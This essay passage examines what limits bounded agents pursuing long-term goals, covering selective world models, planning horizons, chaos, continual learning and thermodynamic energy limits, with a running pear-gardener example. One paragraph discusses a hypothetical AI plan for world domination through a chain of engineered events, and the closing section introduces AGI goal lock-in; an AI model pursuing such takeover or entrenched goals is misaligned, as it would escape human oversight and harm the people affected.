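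To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people chose which of two locations had contained an obstacle. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. Two further groups did no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail of markers along someone else's route. The theory still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for these groups' answers.

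In another version, participants could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it, and they tended to inspect the ones that were relevant according to the theory. Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and measures from standard search methods. Across all nine sets of measurements, removing the theory's predictions from the combined statistical model worsened the model's fit more than removing almost any other predictor. This is good evidence that people choose what to represent, rather than merely forgetting what they didn't use.

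The experiments don't show how people find a good construal. The researchers' program made its predictions by finding the best plan for every subset of the seven obstacles, which meant solving 128 versions of each maze. Doing this would take an agent far more computation than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this, and they leave the actual method to future research. People may rely on experience with similar tasks, in which case the simplification is another product of amortised computation.

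### One goal and many

The results on world models and on simplification are consistent because they concern different kinds of agents. An agent that must be ready for many goals needs a detailed model, while an agent with one known goal can omit whatever doesn't affect that goal. In Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem, which connects the two cases, an agent receives some information, stores a summary of it, and later learns what decision it faces. It must decide as well as possible while storing as little as it can. If the range of possible decisions is wide enough, the summary has to contain everything the information reveals about the state of the world.

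Each new kind of decision an agent may face can make another detail worth keeping. Suppose a gardener inspects a tree, finds that the chance of diseased roots is 20, 50 or 80 percent, and must act on the result next year. If the only decision will be whether to dig up the tree, which is worthwhile above 60 percent, the gardener only needs to write down "dig" or "don't dig". If the gardener may also have to decide on a treatment that is worthwhile above 30 percent, the note must distinguish all three results.

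A single long-horizon goal can fall anywhere between these extremes. If the environment is stable and someone has already found a good routine, a gardener may need only that routine and a calendar to grow pears for eight years. If diseases, droughts and new neighbours can all disrupt the plan, the gardener will face many different problems and can't know at the start which ones. The gardener then needs much of the general knowledge that an agent with many goals would need, but can still leave out facts that don't affect the pears.

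An agent can postpone some of this work by looking again when a problem arises. Ho and colleagues describe a version of their theory in which people revise their construal as they move through a maze, adding obstacles when they become relevant. This works in a maze because the obstacles stay where they are, but in a long project some evidence disappears. The gardener can test the soil again in year six, but can't go back and see which branches were diseased in year two. Limited memory is best used for information that may matter later and that the agent can't collect then.

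## How far ahead a bounded agent can usefully plan

An agent with a world model can simulate the future by predicting the next step, feeding that prediction back into the model, and repeating. Even if each step is nearly right, a long simulation can end up far from reality, so the agent has to decide how far ahead to look.

### How small errors grow

How fast a simulation goes wrong depends on what the environment does to deviations. Suppose the model adds an error of one unit at every step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by L. After k steps, the total error is 1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1):

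| Effect of the environment on errors | L | 10 steps | 60 steps | 416 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dampens them | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 1 | 10 | 60 | 416 |
| Amplifies them | 1.1 | 16 | 3,035 | 1.7 × 10^18 |

A pear tree involves all three kinds of process. The effect of one overwatering fades with each dry week that follows. If the gardener overestimates the trunk's growth by the same amount each week, the errors add up. A fungus spreads from leaf to leaf, so a small undercount of infected leaves in May becomes a large one by August.

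A learned model's error at each step can also grow during a simulation. The model is trained on real situations, but after the first step it works from situations it has predicted itself, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

*HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that controls simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. It plans a few steps, takes one, observes the result and plans again. The researchers kept its model fixed and changed only how far ahead it planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the system beat its usual 6-step setting only at balancing the pole. On the other tasks it did 9 to 86 percent worse, and planning took three to five times as long. Model error may not explain the whole decline, because the planner considered a fixed number of candidate plans and so searched the possible longer plans less thoroughly.

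### When a shorter horizon gives better results

An agent with a poor model can do better by ignoring part of the future it cares about. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is set by the goal, from the planning horizon, which the agent can choose. They express both as discount factors, where a factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. An agent whose goal has a factor of 0.99 cares about roughly the next 100 steps, but it can plan with a factor of 0.9, as if only the next 10 mattered.

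Planning less far ahead can help because it reduces overfitting. A planner picks whichever plan looks best in its model, which favours plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 10 plans are all worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 6.5. With 1,000 such plans, it will seem to be worth about 8.2, though it is still worth only 5. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines ways to reduce this effect, including shorter horizons.

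Jiang and colleagues prove that a shorter planning horizon reduces the number of policies that could be optimal. With a planning factor of 0, there is normally only one, which always takes the highest immediate reward. As the factor approaches 1, many policies could each be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, including at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in an environment with 10 states and 2 actions.

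They also prove a limit on how much value the agent loses compared with the best policy. If the agent has observed the result of each action in each state n times, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

R_max·(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

γ_eval is the goal's discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, and R_max is the largest reward per step. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning factor. The first term accounts for later rewards the agent overlooks. It falls as the planning horizon lengthens and reaches zero when that horizon matches the goal's. The second term accounts for mistakes caused by errors in the model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

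Take the environment with 10 states and 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, a goal with a factor of 0.99 and a δ of 0.05. If H is the planning horizon and |Π| is set to its maximum of 1,024, the limit is about (100 − H) + 5.2H²/√n:

| Planning horizon | Overlooked rewards | Model mistakes, n = 10,000 | Total | Model mistakes, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
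| 50 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 13 | 63 |
| 100 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 52 | 52 |

The best planning horizon lengthens as data accumulates. With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the limit on the agent's loss is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps. With a million, it is lowest at about 96, almost the goal's full horizon. The limits themselves are of little use, because the agent could never lose more than 100 in total and a guarantee of 95 barely improves on that.

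Jiang and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 randomly generated environments of the same size. The agents learned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, equivalent to a horizon of only two or three steps. But random environments favour short horizons because each action scatters the agent among five states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. Other choices have longer effects, such as a pruning cut, which affects a tree for years. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of rewards and transitions that determine how much an agent can lose by looking only a short way ahead, even with an accurate model.

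A shortage of computation has much the same effect as a shortage of data. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate model of a problem with far too many states to search fully. Whether the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures, it did best at an intermediate planning depth, and that depth increased with the number of simulations.

An agent can estimate its own best horizon by planning with part of its data and checking the plans against the rest. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, the agent did almost as well as with the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. In the *POMRL* (2022) experiments, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge of the environment lengthened the best horizon, as did having more data. For example, a gardener who has read other growers' records can plan further ahead than one who has only watched a single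 tree.

Even with a perfect model, looking further ahead eventually stops helping. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) cites a proof that extending the horizon beyond some point cannot improve the policy. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) discusses the effective planning window, the shortest lookahead W that always leads to optimal choices. For a task of T steps with A actions, an agent needs at most T²·A^W samples to learn to act well. A task with 60 steps, 10 actions and a window of 3 therefore needs at most 3.6 million samples, compared with 10^60 possible action sequences. But a gardener who counts only pears sees no reward for years, so looking three weeks ahead can't show which actions are better. Subgoals such as healthy roots by autumn can bring the target close enough for a short lookahead to work.

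### The limit set by chaos

Some environments stay unpredictable however much data an agent collects. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, roughly as e^(λt), where λ is a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If an agent measures the present with an initial error e₀ and can tolerate an error of E, its forecast is useful for a time of about

t = (1/λ)·ln(E/e₀).

Because of the logarithm, measuring 1,000 times more finely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or 6.9/λ, to that time.

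In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how many bounces ahead a ball's path can be predicted. The ball bounces between three disks with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres between them. If it strikes a disk slightly off its expected course, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next disk the deviation is at least five times larger. λ is therefore about ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. If the launch is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the radius of a disk after about 3 bounces. A launch 1,000 times more accurate extends this to between 7 and 8 bounces. Another factor of 1,000 reduces the initial error to the size of an atom and extends the limit to 12 bounces. Predicting further is impossible in principle, because in quantum mechanics a more precise position makes the velocity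 less certain.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaos limits what any physical agent can predict, however intelligent it is. Weather simulations, for example, are accurate for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than historical averages. An agent can't plan around results it can't predict, so extra intelligence helps it less and less.

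For some systems the limit may be even stricter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in fluids with motion on many scales, two almost identical states become completely different within a fixed time, so better measurements can't extend a forecast beyond it. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes this as a much more extreme kind of unpredictability than ordinary chaos. For example, if the first thousandfold improvement in measurement added eight days to a forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, no number of improvements could add more than 16 days.

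Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. A gardener can't know whether there will be frost on 10 April eight years from now, but can estimate how often April frosts occur. Statistical prediction fails if the statistics themselves change chaotically, or if the system can settle into several patterns depending on how it starts.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is more useful for short-term goals than for long-term ones, citing evidence that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb for the long term also takes skill, and that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, more than extra intelligence. AI Impacts thinks intelligence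 is plausibly less of an advantage for long-term goals, but doubts that the advantage disappears.

### Steering without a forecast

Heninger notes that good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the board. They therefore don't need to predict 12 bounces. Critics on the forum LessWrong argue that this undermines the conclusion about skill in *You can’t predict a game of pinball*. One reviewer cites the claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

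Feedback lets an agent control a process it can't predict far ahead. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and place it within 1 millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to 5 millimetres by the next disk, where the player would correct it again, and the player could keep doing this for any number of bounces. Without the nudges, the error would exceed the radius of a disk after two bounces.

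Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five, so the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of new information per bounce. A forecaster needs just as much information but would have to get all of it from a single measurement before the launch, which is impossible. Feedback lets the player spread the sensing and computation across the bounces.

The agent also has to be fast and strong enough. According to AI Impacts, it must be able to influence the system in the same way as the disturbances do, and faster than chaos amplifies them. For instance, people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust the seeding daily. A critic on LessWrong adds that speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, confine chaotic plasma using fairly simple control systems that react extremely quickly.

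Agents can also choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable planner would look for such plans. For example, a gardener who doesn't know which diseases will arrive can plant several resistant varieties. Agents can sometimes make their surroundings more predictable instead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which can swing chaotically but stays upright if it vibrates fast enough. A gardener can do something similar with a greenhouse, which keeps out most of the weather.

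The same essay objects that the argument from chaos would also show that humans can't achieve anything difficult. This is unfair to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some abilities have a ceiling. Their argument works well against the kind of plan AI Impacts mocks, in which an AI makes a remark that changes someone's tone of voice and so starts a chain of events that ends in world domination. No agent could foresee every step. But the argument doesn't show how many valuable goals require such plans, and the pinball players suggest that many don't.

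### Worlds too large for a fixed model

Feedback also matters in environments that aren't chaotic, because an agent may be too small to store a good model of them. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of all of it. The AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton go further with the big world hypothesis. As summarized in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. Javed and Sutton infer that the agent should keep updating its approximations instead of settling on a final one.

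An agent with limited memory can make much better use of it by continuing to learn. Suppose an orchard's soil has a moisture level of 20 in some years and 80 in others, with a 10 percent chance of switching each year. The switches may follow exact rules, but they involve far too many causes for the gardener to record. If the gardener can remember only one number and never changes it, the estimate will be off by 30 on average. If the gardener replaces the number every year with the latest measurement, the estimate will be right in 90 percent of years and off by 60 in the rest, for an average error of 6.

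*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with limited memory. In a very simple world, they learn best by staying close to the standard rules of probability. The more complex the world is relative to the agent, the further the best way of learning departs from those rules.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is also its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

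The Game of Life also shows how the amount an agent must know grows with the horizon. A cell's colour after k steps can depend on (2k + 1)² cells, which is 9 cells for one step, 441 for 10 and almost 700,000 for 416. An agent that can store 1,000 cells can't record every cell that might affect a given cell's colour 16 steps later. It can sometimes predict that far ahead by finding a pattern that makes most of those cells irrelevant, but not every part of the grid has such a pattern.

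Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal they call interactivity. An agent's interactivity is high if its future behaviour is complex but much easier to predict when its past behaviour is known. They prove that an agent maximising a practical version of this measure is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

This proof doesn't show that every agent in a big world must keep learning. In the practical version, interactivity is the improvement in prediction that comes from continued learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. A gardener who wants pears may do well with a fixed calendar if the climate is stable. The soil example supports the hypothesis better, but it requires conditions that change in ways the agent can't model and still stay stable long enough for recent observations to be useful.

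Continued learning can also be hard to sustain. Lewandowski and colleagues tested neural networks in a setting where each agent observed only its own actions. Standard deep networks soon lost their interactivity, but simpler linear networks kept it and improved as they grew larger.

### Which distant goals need exact forecasts

An agent can keep its model up to date and still be unable to predict far ahead. In the orchard, next year's moisture level has a 90 percent chance of matching this year's, but the chance falls to 58 percent for the level in eight years, little better than a coin toss. This decline matters to a gardener who must choose a pear tree now for the conditions in year eight, but not to one who chooses vegetables afresh each year and only has to predict one year ahead.

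Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, study how the value of long-range forecasts depends on the ability to adjust. In their model, an agent tries to match changing conditions and loses more the further it is from the ideal choice. It also pays a penalty for changing its choice, which grows with the square of the change and with a number α. The best choice in each period is a weighted average of the previous choice and the conditions the agent expects now and later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the approximate weights are:

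| α | Previous choice | Conditions now | One period ahead | Two periods ahead | Three or more ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

If adjustment is free, the agent can ignore the future and respond when it arrives. Millner and Heyen consider an adjustment cost of α = 3 fairly large, since an agent facing it follows less than 10 percent of the variation in conditions. Even then, forecasts for three or more periods ahead have a combined weight of only 7 percent. They conclude that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

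Their model assumes that the agent can always change course. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts this with farmers who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it if the weather is bad. Such decisions do require a forecast that extends to the outcome.

A gardener who wants to grow pears within eight years needs to forecast only weeks or months ahead when watering, pruning and treating disease, because they can see the results and respond. The choice of tree and site is hard to reverse, but it rarely needs an exact forecast, since the gardener can pick a tree that tolerates both wet and dry soil or install drainage later. A goal like this can be feasible even when prediction is severely limited, because many different futures lead to a good crop.

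Intelligence helps less when a goal depends on one precise outcome of a chaotic process. If the gardener bets today that it will rain on the orchard on a particular afternoon in eight years, no amount of intelligence will improve the odds much beyond the historical average, unless the gardener can influence the rain. The same is true of plans that require a long series of exactly timed events with no chance to intervene.

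Goals that outlast the agent are harder to classify. Someone who plants a forest to mature in 300 years can't respond to droughts in its third century. They can choose species that tolerate a wide range of climates, or rely on later foresters to replant and adapt. If they rely on later foresters, they don't have to predict 300 years of weather, but the plan depends on people still wanting the forest.

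## What energy limits rule out

An agent that corrects its course every week needs shorter forecasts than one that plans everything at the start, but both must compute, and computing uses energy. Physics sets a minimum for part of this energy. The minimum is far too small to matter to a gardener thinking about a pear tree, but some planning methods need so many computations that no energy source could power them.

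### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This turns two possible states into one, so it lowers the memory's entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. If the surroundings have a temperature T, they must absorb at least

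kT ln 2

of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (300 kelvins), this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space, it is a hundred times lower.

Present computers use much more energy than the limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that the processors used to train AI models perform 2.5 × 10^11 arithmetic operations per joule. At that rate, each operation uses about 1.4 billion times the limit for erasing one bit, although the gap per bit is smaller because one operation erases many bits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second at the limit, but nobody knows how many it really erases. If it performed 10^15 simple operations per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, each would use about 7 million times the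 limit for one bit. Some parts of living cells come much closer to the limit. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ribosomes, which build proteins, are within a factor of ten of it.

### The energy a blind search uses

Suppose an agent with 10 actions per step checks every possible sequence and erases one bit for each, far fewer than a real program would. A 30-step search erases 10^30 bits, which takes about 3 × 10^9 joules at room temperature, or 800 kilowatt-hours, about a month's electricity for an American household. A 60-step search takes about 3 × 10^39 joules, the Sun's entire output for roughly 240,000 years.

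With an energy supply of E, the longest possible search is log₁₀(E / (kT ln 2)) steps, so the horizon grows only with the logarithm of energy:

| Energy supply | Longest full search at room temperature |
|---|---|
| 800 kilowatt-hours | 30 steps |
| The Sun's output for a year | 54 steps |
| The Sun's output for 10 billion years | 64 steps |
| All the mass in the observable universe, converted to energy | 90 steps |

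Better hardware helps just as little, since computers a billion times more efficient would extend the search by only nine steps.

Other methods use very little energy by comparison. The 600 million multiplications in the gardener's 60-week dynamic programming plan would use about 0.002 joules on present hardware. Good subgoals can also let an agent avoid the blind search.

### Computing without erasing

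The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, and a computer can avoid most erasure. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on how advanced civilisations might use their resources, describes the standard method: the computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to its starting state. In principle, it needs energy only to set up the input and record the answer. Recording the best 60-step sequence takes about 200 bits, or 6 × 10^−19 joules at the limit.

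Reversible computing doesn't shorten the search, though. The computer still has to check all 10^60 sequences, which no machine has time for, and running each check backwards roughly doubles the work.

It also can't reduce the energy to zero in practice. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, a reply to Sandberg and colleagues, point out that driving a computation forward at a finite speed causes a kind of friction. The loss per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so slower is better. But if errors occur at a constant rate, a slower computer makes more of them per step, and correcting errors requires erasure. The total loss for a step of t seconds is therefore about

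a/t + b·t,

where a measures friction and b the rate of errors. It is lowest when t = √(a/b).

Suppose friction uses one Landauer unit (kT ln 2) of energy in a computing step that lasts a nanosecond, and errors require the computer to erase one bit per second. The computer then uses the least energy per step, about 1/16,000 of a unit, when each step takes about 30 microseconds. If checking a sequence takes one such step, this saving lets a blind search cover sequences only four actions longer, while the computer runs about 30,000 times more slowly.

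### What memory and prediction use

An agent that follows a changing world also uses energy to keep its memory up to date. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied physical systems that respond to a varying signal, such as a sensor that tracks the weather. The sensor's state contains some information about the current signal (I_mem) and some about the next one (I_pred). Still and colleagues proved that when the signal changes, the system wastes an average of

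kT ln 2 · (I_mem − I_pred),

with information measured in bits. Information that predicts nothing therefore turns into wasted energy.

Suppose wet and dry weeks are equally common and each week has a 90 percent chance of matching the one before. A sensor that records this week's weather has 1 bit about the present but only 0.53 bits about next week, so it wastes 0.47 Landauer units a week. The waste would rise to a whole unit if each week's weather were independent of the last, and fall to zero if the weather never changed.

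This theorem assumes that the system starts in equilibrium, stays in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, and doesn't influence the signal. It also counts only information about the next step as predictive, so a gardener's note about a disease that returns every six years would count as useless this week, even though it serves the goal. But the energy penalty is tiny, about 2 × 10^−11 joules for a gigabyte of useless notes.

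Most agents do influence what they observe, and Fiderer and colleagues extend the theory to them. In their model, an agent repeatedly receives a physical symbol, its observation, and changes it into another symbol, its action. It can extract energy by turning predictable symbols into random ones. The most it can gain per round, in Landauer units, is on average

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

where H(A|M) is the uncertainty about the action given the agent's memory, and H(S|M) is the uncertainty about the observation.

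Fiderer and colleagues proved that if actions don't affect observations, the most efficient agents predict as well as their memory allows and keep no record of what they did. If actions do affect observations, predicting well can conflict with keeping no record. In one of their environments, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent gains the most, 0.27 units per round, by picking action 0 at random about 71 percent of the time and forgetting its choice. If it remembered each choice, it would predict better but lose 0.29 units per round, because its actions would no longer be random relative to its memory.

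This is also a theorem, but it proves only that such environments exist, and it applies to agents whose only goal is energy. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research. A gardener who has to remember last winter's pruning to plan this winter's can easily spare a fraction of a Landauer unit.

An agent that must act before knowing what comes next loses additional energy. Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proved in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* that, for the most efficient classical agent, this extra loss per step equals the information its memory holds about the latest exchange minus what it holds about the next one. In their example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. If he repeats a question immediately, she must repeat her answer. Otherwise, she must answer at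 random. Alice has to remember 2 bits, the last question and her answer, but these contain only 0.5 bits about the next exchange. She therefore loses 1.5 units per step that she could avoid losing by hearing a long series of questions before answering any. A quantum memory would reduce the loss to 0.5 units.

Over 416 steps, Alice's extra loss is 624 units, or about 2 × 10^−18 joules. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the energy needed for a blind search increases tenfold with each step. Step-by-step commitment therefore puts no practical limit on how long an agent can pursue a goal.

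An agent's other limits can also reduce the energy it collects. *Work extraction with feedback control using limited resources* (Hartle, Wolpert and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that measure a system and then choose from a short list of ways to extract energy from it. Noisy measurements and a lack of suitable actions reduce the yield, and a badly chosen action can use more energy than it extracts. An agent that reuses its memory must also erase each measurement, which takes at least as much energy as the information could yield. Choosing actions well can therefore matter as much to a bounded agent as getting more information.

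### Intelligence in bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of how efficiently an agent uses energy. One is how many bits of new information about its environment the agent learns and retains per joule. The other is how many bits of control it has per joule, where control means how reliably its actions can determine what it observes after a fixed number of steps.

Takahashi and Hayashi derive an upper limit on learning of 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat at room temperature. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent reuses its memory and that its entropy is the same on average at the end of each episode as at the start. If the agent gets blank memory without spending energy on it and has unlimited time, it can copy information reversibly and learn any number of bits per joule. For control, they offer a limit of similar size only as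 a plausible benchmark.

The measurements depend on conventions, such as which energy to count and what counts as learning. In one example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model can encode a text of a billion tokens in 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits, but training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the extra training yielded about 0.1 bits per joule. If the test text were a thousand times longer, the result for the same models would be about 100 bits per joule. Such figures can help compare systems tested in the same way, but they don't show how close a system is to a physical limit on intelligence.

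### Thinking forever on finite energy

The most ambitious goals have no end date. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that living things could think forever on a finite supply of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Krauss and Starkman reject his argument in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

Dyson assumed that suitably redesigned creatures could live at any temperature and that their speed of thought would be proportional to it. The energy needed for each thought would be proportional to temperature too. Creatures at 3 kelvins would think a hundred times more slowly than creatures at 300 and use a hundredth of the energy per thought, so they would need only a ten-thousandth of the power. But the rate at which they could radiate waste heat would fall even faster, with the cube of the temperature. Dyson's solution was for the creatures to hibernate for a growing share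 of the time and keep radiating heat while they slept.

If beings lower their temperature in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the age of the universe, and reduce the share of time they spend awake at the same rate, their total amount of thought grows like t^0.2 and the energy they still need shrinks like t^−0.2. Each time the universe becomes 100,000 times older, their total thought grows tenfold and the energy they need for the rest of time falls to a tenth. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

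Krauss and Starkman object that the universe may not keep cooling. If a cosmological constant (an unchanging energy of empty space) is causing the universe's accelerating expansion, faint radiation will keep everything above a minimum temperature. Every thought will then use at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy will allow only a finite number of thoughts. But Freese finds in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that life could continue indefinitely under simple alternatives to a cosmological constant, because the radiation would keep cooling.

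Other objections apply to any expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Krauss and Starkman also argue that a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it must erase old thoughts to keep having new ones. A finite system can't do this infinitely often on finite energy, and without erasure it could only reshuffle the same information. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the core of his argument holds if the creatures are analog computers, which store information in continuously varying quantities. But his scenario still fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

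If the objections are right, no agent can achieve a goal that requires new thoughts forever. They matter much less for a goal with an end date. Krauss and Starkman estimate that energy would allow life to continue for more than 10^50 years, so this limit would not stop an agent from growing a forest that matures in 300 years.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Even if an agent can do only a finite amount of computation, it might raise that limit by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that nobody has seen any aliens because advanced civilisations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature of space will have fallen from about 3 kelvins to its minimum of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvins. By the Landauer formula, each joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does in space today. The mass of the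 Earth, converted to energy, could then power more computation than the observable universe could now.

In practice the gain would be smaller. Computing heats a civilisation, and at the minimum temperature it would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. In a scenario that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, a civilisation with the mass of a supercluster of galaxies would wait about 270 billion years and run at 10^−8 kelvins. It would use about as much power as a large power plant produces and could erase 10^93 bits in total, enough for a blind search of only 93 steps.

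Bennett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to wait yet. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, whose temperature determines how much energy each erasure takes. But an agent can put that entropy into any matter that is not yet in equilibrium. If it has a hot rock and a cold one, an engine running on the heat flow between them can move entropy from a memory into the cold rock until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space.

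An agent therefore uses up order, one bit for each bit it erases, whether it erases them now or in a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that ordered resources other than energy could be used to erase bits, but expected that producing them would take work unless they already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues answer that the present universe is full of them. Their reply doesn't make a blind search any easier, because a search that erases one bit for each of 10^60 sequences still uses up 10^60 bits of order.

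Waiting does pay once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. If this matter is r times as hot as the background, the number of bits it can still erase is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r.

An agent that uses the temperature difference when r is 10 gets 6.7 units of erasure, while one that waits until r is 100 gets 94.4. The first agent can't make up the loss later, because its matter has already cooled to the background temperature, and using each small difference that appears as the background cools further yields almost nothing. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model omits many features of a real expanding universe. Still, their reply defeats the original argument for waiting, because stars and planets are far from a common temperature.

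### Which goals energy excludes

The energy needed to pursue a goal depends mainly on the method and hardly at all on how far away the goal is. If the gardener thinks about the tree for an hour a week, a 20-watt brain uses about 8 kilowatt-hours over the eight years. A blind search over just the first 60 weeks would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in 240,000 years. The gardener needs so little energy because habits, subgoals and other people's knowledge replace nearly all of the search.

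Energy limits rule out a goal with an end date only when every method of achieving it needs too much energy. Suppose an agent wants to find a text whose SHA512 hash is zero. Unless the function has an undiscovered weakness, an ordinary computer has to try about 10^154 texts. If each attempt erases one bit, converting all the mass in the observable universe to energy would provide enough for only about 10^122 attempts, even at the lowest temperature space will ever reach. Reversible computing could reduce the energy used per attempt, but not the number of attempts. That many attempts would take too long anyway, so the energy limit adds little.

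Energy also limits how much of something an agent can get. An agent that wants as many proofs or happy minds as possible will eventually have to stop, but it can still pursue that goal well. Only a goal that requires an infinite amount, such as having new thoughts forever, is impossible in principle, and even that depends on how the universe expands.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is the same whatever goal the computation serves. Some goals require more memory or computation than others, and an agent that wants to keep its goal for a very long time must also spend energy correcting errors in the stored copy. But these differences come from how much memory, computation and error correction a goal requires, so energy limits give no independent reason to expect bounded agents to have some goals and not others.

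## Whether a goal can be kept unchanged over long periods

An agent can store an exact description of its goal for a very long time using few resources, but it may still stop acting on that goal. For example, a gardener might keep a note that reads "grow pears" but come to care more about the tree's shade. Whether the gardener still follows the note depends on how years of experience change the gardener.

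### Storing a goal

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution preserve almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument starts with the ability to make copies.

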